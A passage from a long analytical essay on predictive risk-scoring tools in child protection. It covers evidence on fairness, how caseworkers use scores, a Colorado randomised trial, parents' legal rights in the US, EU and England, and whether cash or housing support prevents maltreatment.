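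In an earlier study, Cheng and colleagues asked 12 parents and social workers which definition of fairness they preferred for this kind of tool. The participants slightly favoured equalised odds over statistical parity and leaving race out of the model. The AFST leaves race out, but other inputs can act as proxies for it, and at a threshold of 15 its scores are far from statistical parity.

Equalised odds allows for real differences in danger between groups, but an agency can check it only against its own records. Suppose that Group B also has 40 children in danger, but nobody ever discovered the danger to 20 of them. The records count those 20 as safe, so the tool flags only a quarter of them, or five. It also flags 15 of the other 20. According to the records, the tool still satisfies equalised odds perfectly, but it finds only 20 of Group B's 40 endangered children, compared with 30 of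 40 in Group A.

Racial and class disparities are central to Keddell's argument that meeting a statistical measure of fairness does not settle whether a tool is just. The records these tools use cover only reported abuse, and they depend on things that have little to do with the child. In one New Zealand model, for example, the local office that handled a case was the fourth most important of 15 predictors of substantiation. A smaller racial gap is not always an improvement, because an agency could produce one by protecting fewer Black children, which Keddell considers just as bad an outcome.

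Keddell also raises objections that would apply even if the scores were accurate. Parents are scored partly on what happened in families who resemble them, whereas the law normally judges people by their own conduct. They have usually not agreed to let the government link their records, and they can hardly dispute a calculation they don't understand. Keddell concedes that many of her criticisms also apply to human decision-makers, and the large gap among Allegheny's high-scoring families before the AFST supports that concession. She replies that a number makes the bias harder to see and dispute.

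Fairness measures also count flags regardless of what they lead to. Keddell points out that an offer of better housing has very different consequences from an investigation for child abuse.

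## How do workers use the scores, and do children fare better?

The workers who see a high score largely determine whether it leads to an investigation, an offer of help or nothing at all. They may ignore the tool, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and then it can neither protect children nor do the damage critics fear. They may also follow it blindly, which researchers call automation bias, and repeat the errors in its data.

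### When the AFST showed wrong scores

The faulty database queries after the AFST's launch let researchers see whether staff would follow a wrong score, which nobody could ethically test on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores on workers' screens with the scores the model should have produced. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required staff to investigate and families with an open investigation.

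Staff changed which referrals they investigated when they began using the tool. They still investigated about 45 percent overall, probably because the agency investigates as many as it has staff for. The investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 percent among referrals that met the high-risk rule and fell among those with low and moderate scores.

Staff did not always follow the tool, though. They investigated 66 percent of all referrals that the screen labelled as mandatory to investigate and screened out the rest, which required a supervisor's approval. They investigated only 57 percent of the referrals that had the label by mistake.

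A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can lead staff to leave a child at risk. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of referrals whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They were about as likely to investigate a referral that should have had the high-risk label whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. They corrected less for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

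The workers probably did not realise the software was at fault. The screen showed none of the facts behind a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if it had. More likely, workers listened to the caller, read the file and reached a judgment that matched the correct score because both rested on many of the same facts. For example, a screener could read about four earlier reports in the file even if the software had counted none.

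The results of investigations suggest that staff were often right. Among the referrals they investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and in 15 percent of the others. This is weaker evidence than a hospital record would be, because opening a case is also a staff decision.

Some scepticism was also justified when the software worked, because the scores still drew on a model that predicted new reports. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later dropped that model because it considered new reports an unreliable sign of serious abuse or neglect.

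These screeners had learned their job without a score and could still look up the original records. New staff may behave differently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked before the tool existed. The senior workers were also far more likely to investigate, even when the score and other case features were the same. Child protection agencies have high staff turnover, so they could lose some of the independent judgment that limited the damage in Allegheny as experienced screeners leave.

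### Guessing games and repair work

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed Allegheny's call screeners. According to Saxena and Guha, Kawakami's team found that screeners had received very little information about how the AFST worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved in ways they did not expect. The screeners played a game together to learn more about it. Workers can learn from such games what score the model is likely to produce, but not whether the score is right, because the removal it predicts may be two years away.

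Saxena and Guha studied a different kind of tool in their own fieldwork. At the agency where they spent two years, caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into the algorithms themselves. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the tools were used to judge children's mental health needs, choose foster carers, set the carers' pay and assess the risk of sex trafficking. Caseworkers had no statistical training, but the law required them to use the tools.

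When these tools worked badly, they disrupted the agency's procedures, and caseworkers had to fix the problems. Saxena and Guha call this "repair work". Caseworkers did it on top of their ordinary duties, with the same deadlines and limited resources.

One of the algorithms, CANS, rates a child's mental health needs and risks, and its scores also influenced how much foster parents received. According to the summary, caseworkers often manipulated the scores to raise the pay because good foster homes were scarce. For instance, a caseworker afraid of losing a good foster mother might rate a boy as more troubled than he is. This may let him keep his home, but his file would then exaggerate his problems, and a model trained on such files would treat the inflated scores as accurate.

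This example supports the critique better than most of the evidence on hotline scores. The agency had too few foster homes, a structural problem, and its staff responded by changing what they recorded about a child. The finding about extra work applies less to the AFST, which uses existing records and gives screeners no additional form to fill in.

### Extreme scores and middling ones

In Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers had three hours of training on their tool before using it. They spent about 12 minutes on each report, reading the family's history and then the new allegation, and discussing both before they opened the score. Eiermann and colleagues, who analysed the transcripts, found that the team's response to the score depended on whether it agreed with what they already thought.

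When the score matched the team's decision, the team said so and moved on. One worker remarked that a low score "makes sense" for a report they were about to screen out. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision.

Middling scores frustrated the workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as "useless". An 8 or a 12 did not help the teams decide whether to investigate. They never agreed on a level of predicted risk above which they would investigate, though they could have, since the percentages were on the same screen.

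When a score contradicted the team's judgment, workers looked for faults in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular problems such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of this criticism was correct. In one case, the only item in the family's history was a drink-driving charge, and a worker pointed out that the tool could not take account of the recent troubles described in the report. But workers also criticized the tool mistakenly, expecting a parent's criminal record to raise the score when this tool does not use criminal records.

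A team that reasons this way can explain away any score it dislikes. Across the reports, the researchers found no significant relationship between the score and the decision to investigate. One worker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

In the two cases where a high score changed the decision, it made workers more cautious. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial details, and the team had decided to screen it out. After seeing a score of 16, a worker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. The other report alleged sexual abuse, and the team had planned to take no further action because another report about the child was already open. After seeing a score of 20, a worker contacted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation.

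A larger study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan 2026), found a different pattern. It compared morning and afternoon screening sessions in a county in the western United States, where a technical limitation meant that the software could display scores only in the morning. The data included about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Teams with access to scores investigated fewer low-risk reports, and they chose the less intrusive response more often for the reports they screened in. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were small and faded with time. Vaithianathan develops such tools, which makes this modest result more credible.

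### A randomised trial in Colorado

Workers may make better decisions with a score even if they rarely change a decision because of it. Grimon and Mills ran the best test of this, a field experiment in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022.

When a household was first reported, the software randomly assigned it to a group with scores or a comparison group without them. The household was supposed to stay in that group if someone reported it again, so that teams would not see scores for the comparison group later in the trial. Of the 4,681 children in the analysis, 2,098 were in the comparison group.

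Three or four teams of about five workers met every weekday morning. After someone read the caller's allegation aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. For families in the tool group, it showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the highest most prominently. A chart showed the predicted chance of removal at each score, from less than 0.5 percent at 1 to 48 percent at 20. The tool showed no score for the other families. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Workers did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they had one.

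Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. They excluded the first 30 days after a family entered the trial because an investigation can lead to a medical visit.

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Without a score | Change with a score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority visits | 543 | −69 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 137 | −16 (−12%) | 0.335 |
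| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −34 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 12 | −2 (−16%) | 0.585 |

The p-value shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. All six measures fell, but no single measure had a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard. The best-known result, the 21 percent fall in injuries, has a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from about 71 fewer injury visits per 1,000 children to three more. An index that combines all six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046.

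### How firm is the result?

Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them. Most other ways of combining them give similar results. The simplest, which counts each relevant hospital visit once, shows a 13 percent fall with a p-value of 0.10.

Access to the tool cut the share of children with the very worst hospital records from 1.5 to about 0.6 percent (p = 0.004). But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it depends on roughly 20 children.

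There were also errors in the random assignment. The organisation running it accidentally overwrote the status of some families, so Grimon and Mills had to exclude 238 children. A later correction moved 80 children from the comparison group to the tool group. If none of those 80 had made any of the hospital visits counted in the index, the estimated effect would shrink to 0.04 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.10.

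Other checks are more reassuring. For 11 percent of the tool group, workers tried to open the score but the system failed, and these children fared about the same as the comparison group. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families don't seem to have stopped seeking care.

In the trial's comparison group, 3.5 percent of children entered foster care. The rate was 0.3 percentage points higher with the tool, but the margin of error is so wide that the tool could have reduced removals by a third or increased them by half. New reports fell by about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

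The results on disparities are promising but weak. Without the tool, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had worse hospital records than other children, and Black children appeared to as well. These gaps were 55 to 82 percent smaller with the tool, but none of the changes was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for all the gaps together, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after tracing it to an error in how they had used their statistical software.

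The gap in investigations between low-scoring Black children and other low-scoring children was 43 percentage points without the tool and almost disappeared with it, though some of the groups in this comparison had only a couple of dozen Black children in them. (The text of the study says 60 points, but its regression table gives 43.)

### Why would children fare better?

Teams with a score investigated about 30 percent of families, the same share as teams without one. They were no more likely than the other teams to investigate children with high scores. So if the tool prevented injuries, it was not because workers followed the scores.

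Grimon and Mills think that teams with the tool made better choices about which families to investigate, based on factors the score does not capture. Children whom a team screened out were not investigated, so their later hospital records show how well the team had judged the danger. These children had 0.06 standard deviations less harm when the team had the tool. Among the children who were investigated, about 11 percent were found to have injuries when the team had the tool, compared with 6 percent when it did not.

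Workers knew that the tool used a family's history but not the new allegation, and Grimon and Mills believe that this division of the task freed teams to concentrate on what had changed. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those with words like "unclear" in the notes or discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits their explanation, although they can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

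By a rough calculation, this explanation is right only if each investigation prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than usual. That is more than a third of the difference in hospital harm between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. The two groups of families were alike at the start. If the 70 percent of children whom teams screened out were in less danger than those screened out in the comparison group, by 0.06 standard deviations, the 30 percent they investigated must have been in more danger than those investigated in the comparison group, by 0.06 × 70/30, or 0.14. Yet for harm to fall by 0.05 overall, the investigated children must have ended up about 0.03 better off than their counterparts. The extra harm prevented is the sum of 0.14 and 0.03.

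Such a large improvement is possible if the tool helped teams find a few children in extreme danger. But small trials that barely reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects, and a second trial may well find a smaller effect. The county was also richer than average and 92 percent white. Its decisions were made by teams, whereas in Allegheny a single screener sees the score first.

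The trial also offers evidence on whether agencies should require workers to investigate children with high scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams had screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool and only 0.1 above when they had it. Teams that could see the score were already finding most of the endangered children in this group, so a rule like Allegheny's would have added many investigations for little benefit.

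### Results from other tools

In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found that when supervisors had a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no evidence that racial disparities widened. The fall in reports may mean that children were safer, but the extra placements could account for some of it, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported.

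Eckerd's commercial tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, has less encouraging results. Parker and colleagues (2022) found no reduction in repeat maltreatment. Haim and Vaithianathan describe the study's results as mixed across counties in the same state, with more investigations of poorer families in some and smaller disparities in others. The tool flags open cases that resemble past deaths and serious injuries. These are rare, so it might prevent a few of them without visibly changing repeat maltreatment. Still, the finding gives no evidence that the tool makes children safer.

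In a study of 121 counties, Eiermann found that adopting risk models for use during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 percent. The drop was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change for white children. It may not mean that children were safer, because the agency itself confirms maltreatment, and an investigator who sees a low score may be less inclined to confirm it.

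The Colorado trial is still the best evidence that a score can protect children, because hospitals recorded the injuries and the families with and without a score were comparable.

### What critics and supporters have to concede

If caseworkers mostly discount the scores, the tools probably redirect their attention less than critics fear. Workers in Douglas County defended families against high scores by pointing to hardship that the software could not detect. Cheng and colleagues' finding that Allegheny's screeners reduced the racial gap in the score is also consistent with this. But an agency can weaken workers' resistance by setting a default, as Allegheny did, or by losing the staff who learned to decide without a score.

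This evidence also casts doubt on supporters' promise of more accurate and consistent decisions, because a score can't improve accuracy or consistency much if teams accept it only when it matches their own judgment. The Colorado result doesn't prove that agencies should trust the model more, since workers there were free to disagree with it and did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

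Critics should take the injuries seriously. By the trial's central estimate, a county that switched off a similar tool would have 34 more injury visits per 1,000 reported children. The true figure could be close to zero, but that uncertainty does not justify ignoring the estimate, especially since the tool did not lead to more investigations.

The tool's low cost also weakens the argument that it takes money away from poor families. Grimon and Mills estimate that it costs about $280,000 over the first two years and $15,000 a year after that. At an assumed rent of $1,500 a month, the initial sum would house about 15 families for a year. That would help those families a great deal but do little to reduce a county's housing shortage. Critics have a stronger argument that a tool makes it easier for politicians to neglect housing, but the trial did not test this.

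The trial compared families whose teams had a score with families whose teams did not. It had no third group that was offered help with rent or childcare, so it can't show whether such help would have kept more children out of hospital.

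## Who can question or stop these systems?

Even a tool that reduces injuries overall will score some families wrongly, and those parents have good reason to want to see and dispute their scores. They can usually dispute what an agency does afterwards, such as a finding of maltreatment or the removal of a child, but not the score itself.

### What American parents can find out

States that accept federal child abuse grants must have caseworkers tell parents at first contact what they are accused of. They must also let people appeal a finding of maltreatment, and parents get a court hearing if they face the removal of a child. These rights do not extend to risk scores. The ACLU knows of no agency that tells parents under investigation, or their lawyers, their score, according to the ABA Journal article *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*

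Allegheny County does not show the score to investigators and judges, because a high number could prejudice them. But that leaves parents with no score to dispute in court. Suppose a screener is inclined to take no action on a vague call, but a score of 19 sets the default to "screen in". An investigator visits and finds a toddler in a filthy flat. The parents can tell the judge that the flat is usually clean. Arguing that the visit should never have happened would do them little good, because the judge has to decide whether the child is safe.

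Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, a group that campaigns against needless removals, told the magazine that agencies list the data they use but "don't tell you how much each data point weighs". Allegheny supplies the weights on request, but a mother who wanted to check the calculation would also need the county's value for every input, from her child's earlier referrals to her own months in jail, and to know which version of the model was used to score her.

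If one of those values was wrong, she would struggle to get it changed. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations behind the ACLU's audit of the AFST, lists "no mechanism to amend past data" among the audit's findings.

### A disability complaint in Pittsburgh

The Associated Press (2023) reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the county's use of the AFST discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups.

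The best-known complaint came from Andrew and Lauren Hackney. According to their lawsuit, Andrew has borderline intellectual functioning and the effects of a stroke, and Lauren has a mild intellectual disability (Ward, 2024, *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*). In October 2021, on a doctor's advice, they took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital because she was refusing her bottle. Doctors diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition. In November, someone told the state hotline that the parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often to feed her. Eight days later, the county took the girl into foster care.

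The Hackneys then asked a caseworker what they could do to get their daughter back. According to their lawyer, Robin Frank, the caseworker answered, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If Frank's account is accurate, it conflicts with the county's assurance that caseworkers never see the score. The caseworker may have been guessing, or may have heard about the score from hotline staff. The parents took the answer as an explanation for losing their child and could not check it.

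Justice Department lawyers contacted Frank, who filed a complaint for the Hackneys and filed or helped with complaints for two other families, which concerned mental health conditions and recovery from addiction. She says the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023.

The legal argument is based on the Americans with Disabilities Act. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, told the ABA Journal that the act bars public bodies from using screening tools or criteria that single out disabled people. The Associated Press reported that the ACLU had found that a family's use of county mental and behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score. Putnam-Hornstein replied that she knew of no risk assessment, computerised or manual, that leaves out parents' mental health and drug use.

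Her reply shows that the AFST is not unusual, but a paper form can discriminate too. It matters whether the services add points because the children are in more danger or because agencies and courts remove them more readily. There is evidence that agencies hold disabilities against parents. The US Department of Justice found that Arizona's child protection agency delayed one child's return because of general concerns about a mother with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, rather than anything specific she had done. A model trained on decisions like that would rate similar mothers as riskier than they are.

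The investigation in Pittsburgh has produced no publicly known finding. The department declined to comment to the ABA Journal, and the county did not answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about it. Wexler's group, NCCPR (2026), said in April that it did not know whether the investigation was continuing and doubted that it was.

The Hackneys' own lawsuit has gone further. They sued Allegheny County, three caseworkers and three supervisors on 29 February 2024, according to WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, and by early April 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case. NCCPR expects the algorithm to be "on trial" as well. That may be optimistic, because Ward's detailed account of the lawsuit doesn't mention the AFST, and the allegations it describes are about what people did. A nurse allegedly told the caseworker that she would not send the baby home because the family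 "all seem to have disabilities". The caseworker allegedly wrote down two or three feeds a day when the family had described six to nine. If the Hackneys prove this, they will have shown that prejudice and an inaccurate record can lead to a child being taken from their parents even without an algorithm.

### Does the EU AI Act treat the tools as high-risk?

American parents have to complain after the event, whereas the European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems before anyone is harmed. Stand-alone software counts as high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in the law's Annex III. A listed system can still be used, but its makers must ensure that it performs accurately and must assess and reduce the risks to people's rights, and humans must be able to oversee it.

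The list has no entry for child protection, but two entries come close. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 6(a) covers systems that estimate a person's risk of becoming the victim of a crime, but only if law enforcement bodies, or others acting on their behalf, use them. The table applies examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to child welfare.

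| Use of the score | Closest entry | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking families for scarce places in a support service | 5(a) | Probably: the Commission includes systems that prioritise home-care hours |
| Finding families who may need help, with no effect on who gets it | 5(a) | Probably not: the Commission excludes systems that only identify people who need preventive care |
| Helping police judge whether a child will become a victim of crime | 6(a) | Yes: the Commission includes police tools for domestic violence |
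| Helping a child protection agency choose which reports to investigate | None fits clearly | Uncertain |

The Act may therefore cover a score used to ration nursery places more clearly than one used to trigger an investigation, even though the investigation is a much greater threat to the family. The Commission does count software that flags benefit claims for investigation as high-risk, but benefit claimants have applied for something, unlike parents named in a hotline call. A lawyer could still argue that families get access to services through an investigation, which would bring the hotline under point 5(a). None of the Commission's examples under the two entries concerns a child protection agency. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were also only a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026.

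Under the Commission's interpretation, a human's involvement has no effect on whether a tool's purpose is on the list, so the usual defence that a tool only advises would not help one that falls under an entry. Putnam-Hornstein, for example, told the ABA Journal that the AFST "is advisory only". Makers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, but not for a system that profiles people, which includes giving a family a risk score.

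The duties will also take effect later than planned. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a 2026 amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Annex III is the only category that could cover a child welfare score.

Under the Act, the high-risk label would entitle families to an explanation of the part such a system played in a decision that significantly affects them. EU data protection law may also give them some protection, because it restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Agencies can normally reply that a worker made the decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Families in Europe could argue the same about a default like Allegheny's.

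### England: a mistake stays on file

The AI Act does not apply in England, where parents depend mainly on data protection law. They can ask a council for the personal data it holds about them, but a family that doesn't know it has a score is unlikely to ask. It is hard even to find out which councils use such tools. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children’s social care* reports that 53 councils use them in child and family welfare. This figure appears to come from Dencik and colleagues, whose count also included unrelated systems.

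Parents who find an error in their family's records may not be able to have it removed. *Pre-problem families* (Edwards, Gillies and colleagues, 2024) explains that organisations must keep accurate records, but can meet this duty by documenting a mistake without erasing it. One mother told the researchers that workers had recorded something untrue about her child, which she attributed to stereotypes about her family's background. She got the workers to add a note that the entry was wrong, but the entry stayed. A social worker who opens the file can read the note, but a model that counts entries may ignore it and count the false entry.

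Edwards and colleagues studied parents' views of predictive analytics, which earlier research had largely neglected. They held nine online focus groups with 36 parents, including groups of Black mothers, lone mothers, fathers, and parents of disabled children. Most of these parents had used only services open to everyone. The researchers also interviewed 23 parents who had received family services, ranging from help with parenting to the temporary removal of their children.

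Many parents accepted using data to find families who already had problems. One mother of a disabled child thought being "flagged up" could be good for a struggling family. Parents were far more uneasy about predictions for families with no current problem, and some could not see the logic of them. They objected that people change and that other families' histories should not determine how services treat theirs. A mother who had needed a lot of help when she was young said debts and criminal records drop off a person's file after six years, but social services records are "there for life".

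They also expected the software to miss some children. One father thought it could overlook a family in which the parents were a dentist and a lecturer. Others said that parents already warn each other online not to ask for help. A Black mother called the promise of help "disingenuous" because cuts had left hardly any services to refer a child to.

The study shows what worries parents and why, but not how many share each worry. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and family organisations, and their larger survey did not ask about prediction directly. They are openly critical of the technology, and labelled the quotations with numbers to remind readers how a model reduces parents to scores. Still, the parents' point about mistakes does not depend on how many parents share it. The researchers propose an enforceable right for people to see all the data councils hold about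 them, quick investigation and correction of errors, and regular independent publication of the models' accuracy.

Government policy has mostly encouraged councils to do more with data. Edwards and colleagues cite funding streams from 2021, including some for projects using data on children and families, and the government now supports councils in using AI and other digital technology in children's social care. The family law barrister Baljinder Bath evaluates that approach in *Predictive AI in children’s social care* and, in her subtitle, urges a pause "before we proceed". According to a summary from her chambers, 4PB (2026), she thinks predictive AI could be a force for good but could harm marginalised groups if councils use it without enough care.

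The summary also mentions the hope that AI will relieve staff of paperwork, but a council can use AI for that without using it to predict risk. Software that types up a home visit saves a social worker time, and she can correct the text because she was there. She can't check a forecast about the next two years in the same way.

### Who has actually stopped a tool?

The best-known withdrawals did not result from a family's appeal. Illinois dropped Eckerd's commercial tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, in 2017. Beverly Walker, who ran the state's child welfare department, said it wasn't predicting the bad cases. The tool had rated thousands of children as having at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury, yet gave little warning of several deaths that made the news.

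Los Angeles County gave up a different commercial product that year, after a test on past cases produced many false alarms for each correct warning. The county later tried the model for supervisors that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop. In London, Hackney council ended its pilot because it had not seen the benefits it expected.

Oregon had different reasons for dropping its Safety at Screening Tool in 2022. The decision came soon after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in the AFST, the tool that had inspired Oregon's. Officials told staff that the change would reduce disparities in who gets investigated. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, welcomed the decision and said that children's safety cannot be left to "untested algorithms". But hotline workers switched to a Structured Decision Making form, and the California comparison suggests that a manual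 form can sort families less well than a model, so the change may have reduced disparities but increased other screening errors.

In a 2022 study for the foundation Carnegie UK, Joanna Redden and other researchers examined 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. The main reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal action, and criticism from journalists and campaigners. This fits the child welfare cases, including New Zealand's, where a minister ended the newborn study. Agencies are likely to drop a tool that fails by their own standards or embarrasses them in public. But they may keep one that serves them well and is badly wrong about a few hundred families, because those families don't know enough to complain.

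### Can anyone audit a hunch?

A strong argument for the tools is that researchers can test a published model on thousands of past cases, whereas a hotline worker's hunch leaves little record of the reasons for a decision. The AFST's developers say their work is transparent and they make their models public, according to the Associated Press.

The ACLU's audit supports the view that a formula is easier to question than a screener's judgment. Because the developers had described the rule that gives each household the score of its highest-scoring child, the auditors could show that it affects Black families more. Nobody could have done the same for the unwritten rules of screeners who worked without a tool. Researchers can study human decisions in bulk, as the Michigan research on discrimination did, but they can't rerun a screener's decision with one fact changed, as they can in seconds with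 a formula.

The argument only works if the agency lets people inspect the system. The Associated Press spent a year obtaining the inputs to several child welfare algorithms, and some of the documents were marked "CONFIDENTIAL". Hackney withheld details of its system to protect its supplier's commercial interests. Yeung worries about this kind of outsourcing. Academic scrutiny is also limited. In *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) searched 5,393 records and found 37 empirical studies of predictive analytics in children's services that met their criteria. They conclude that agencies often adopt the tools without adequate scrutiny. A secret model is harder to question than a caseworker, so an agency that wants to claim this advantage has to insist on publication before it signs a contract.

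An audit also comes too late to help a particular family. It can show that a rule is unfair to large households, but the parents in one of those households need somebody to look at their own case. People are easier to question than software. When the Hackneys' caseworker testified that the parents should not see their daughter unsupervised, she also had to acknowledge that the agency had made no effort to have them evaluated for services. Lawyers cannot question a score this way if the court never sees it.

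Agencies could fix part of this cheaply. A logistic regression adds up separate terms, so software can list the facts that raised a score the most. An agency could send parents that list once an investigation is over. In the invented example of the baby with an estimated 40 percent chance of removal, the list would include a parent's time in jail. If the jail record belonged to another woman with the same name, the mother could point out the mistake, and correcting it would lower the estimate to 27 percent.

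## What would acting on structural causes involve, and could data help?

Correcting an error in a mother's file does not help her pay the rent. Critics of risk scores imply that a government would protect more children by helping families with rent than by ranking them by risk. Researchers have tested parts of that idea with tax refunds, cash payments and housing support.

### Does money prevent maltreatment?

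Poor families differ from better-off ones in more than income, so comparing them can't show what extra money would do. *Income and Child Maltreatment* (Rittenhouse, 2023) gets around this problem by using a cutoff in American tax rules. Parents can claim tax benefits for a child from the calendar year of the birth, so a family whose baby arrives in late December can get a refund by the child's third month, while a family whose baby arrives a few days later may wait until the fifteenth. Both can claim for the same number of years, but among low-income Californian families with a first child, those with a December birth received an average of $2,881 more in the baby's first year.

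Rittenhouse, who also worked on the evaluation of racial gaps in Allegheny, compared the two groups' later child protection records. She left out births right around New Year, because parents or doctors may have influenced their timing.

| Outcome | Fall per extra $1,000, first three years | Fall from the whole December benefit, first nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 2.9% | 9% |
| Investigations | 3.3% | 11% |
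| Substantiated referrals | 4.0% | 13% |
| Days in foster care | 8.0% | 22% |

These are large effects for a single payment, but the base rate is low. December children had, on average, 0.022 fewer referrals each in the first three years. Spending $1 million to give 1,000 such families $1,000 each would therefore prevent about eight referrals. Rittenhouse estimates a long-term benefit of up to $3,094 for every $1,000 spent, using a separate estimate of what maltreatment costs over a victim's lifetime.

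All four outcomes also depend on what callers, agencies and courts do. Rittenhouse argues that the harm itself must have fallen, because the effect is largest for foster care, which is used in the most serious cases. That is plausible, but a judge may also be more willing to leave a child with a parent who can pay the heating bill.

Since January 2024, a programme called Rx Kids has offered every expectant mother in Flint, a poor city in Michigan, $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month in the baby's first year, whatever her income. *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Investigations of Infant Maltreatment* (Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues, 2026) compared Flint with a weighted mix of 21 similar cities. Before the programme, child protection investigated allegations involving 21.7 percent of Flint's infants in their first six months. For babies born in 2024 the figure was 15.5 percent,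 while in the other cities it rose slightly. The researchers estimate that the programme cut the rate by 7.0 percentage points, or about a third, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 12.9 points.

This evidence comes from one city and one year of births. Substantiated allegations fell by an estimated 1.3 points, which may be due to chance. Nobody assigned the money at random, and the researchers had no data on older children, so they couldn't check whether investigations were falling across Flint for some other reason. Two of them, Mona Hanna and Luke Shaefer, also wrote the guide for places that want to copy the programme. Still, the main estimate stayed between 5.8 and 7.9 points when the researchers changed the comparison cities and the years. It works out at a reduction of about 7 percent per $1,000, which is more than Rittenhouse's 3 percent but less than the 10 to 15 percent that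 Agarwal and colleagues cite for Alaska's annual payments to residents.

It is less clear why money would help. Earlier research on Rx Kids found less hardship and better mental health among mothers. But *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* reports a randomised trial in which 1,000 poor mothers of newborns received either $333 or $20 a month. Over three years, the mothers who received the larger sum had more income and did more enriching activities with their children. They did not report significantly less hardship, and their psychological distress was, if anything, slightly higher. Money should prevent neglect mainly by reducing hardship and stress, so this null result is a reason for caution about the figures from Flint.

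In *Poverty and Child Neglect*, Jones Harden and Berger (2025) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that income does affect investigations, substantiations and foster care placements. They call poverty reduction "not a panacea" and note that the vast majority of families involved with agencies over neglect have other problems, most often drug misuse, mental illness or violence between partners. In an earlier paper for the National Academies, *Child Welfare Involvement and Intergenerational Poverty*, Thomas, Berger and colleagues found only "suggestive evidence" that tax-based payments reduce the risk.

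Most of the families in the Californian and Flint studies had no child welfare case when they received the money. A randomised trial in Illinois is now testing income support for families already involved with child protection, according to *Increasing Families' Incomes Helps Meet Children's Needs and Reduces Child Welfare Involvement*, an evidence summary by the think tank CBPP.

### Does housing keep families together?

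Researchers have already tested housing support for such families, with mixed results. Bai, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of housing assistance for child welfare-involved families*, combined 15 American studies of supportive housing, which usually means a subsidised home plus help from a case manager. Families who received supportive housing had nearly twice the odds of getting their children back from foster care (odds ratio 1.96, interval 1.67 to 2.31). If 40 percent of families would otherwise be reunited, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 57 percent. But the researchers found minimal effects on removals, new reports and even homelessness.

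The largest trial of supportive housing supports the same conclusion. Urban Institute's *Does Supportive Housing Keep Families Together?* describes how researchers randomly assigned 807 families at five American sites to supportive housing or a control group. A year later, the families with housing support had more stable homes but no significant reduction in removals, according to CLPHA's *New Report*.

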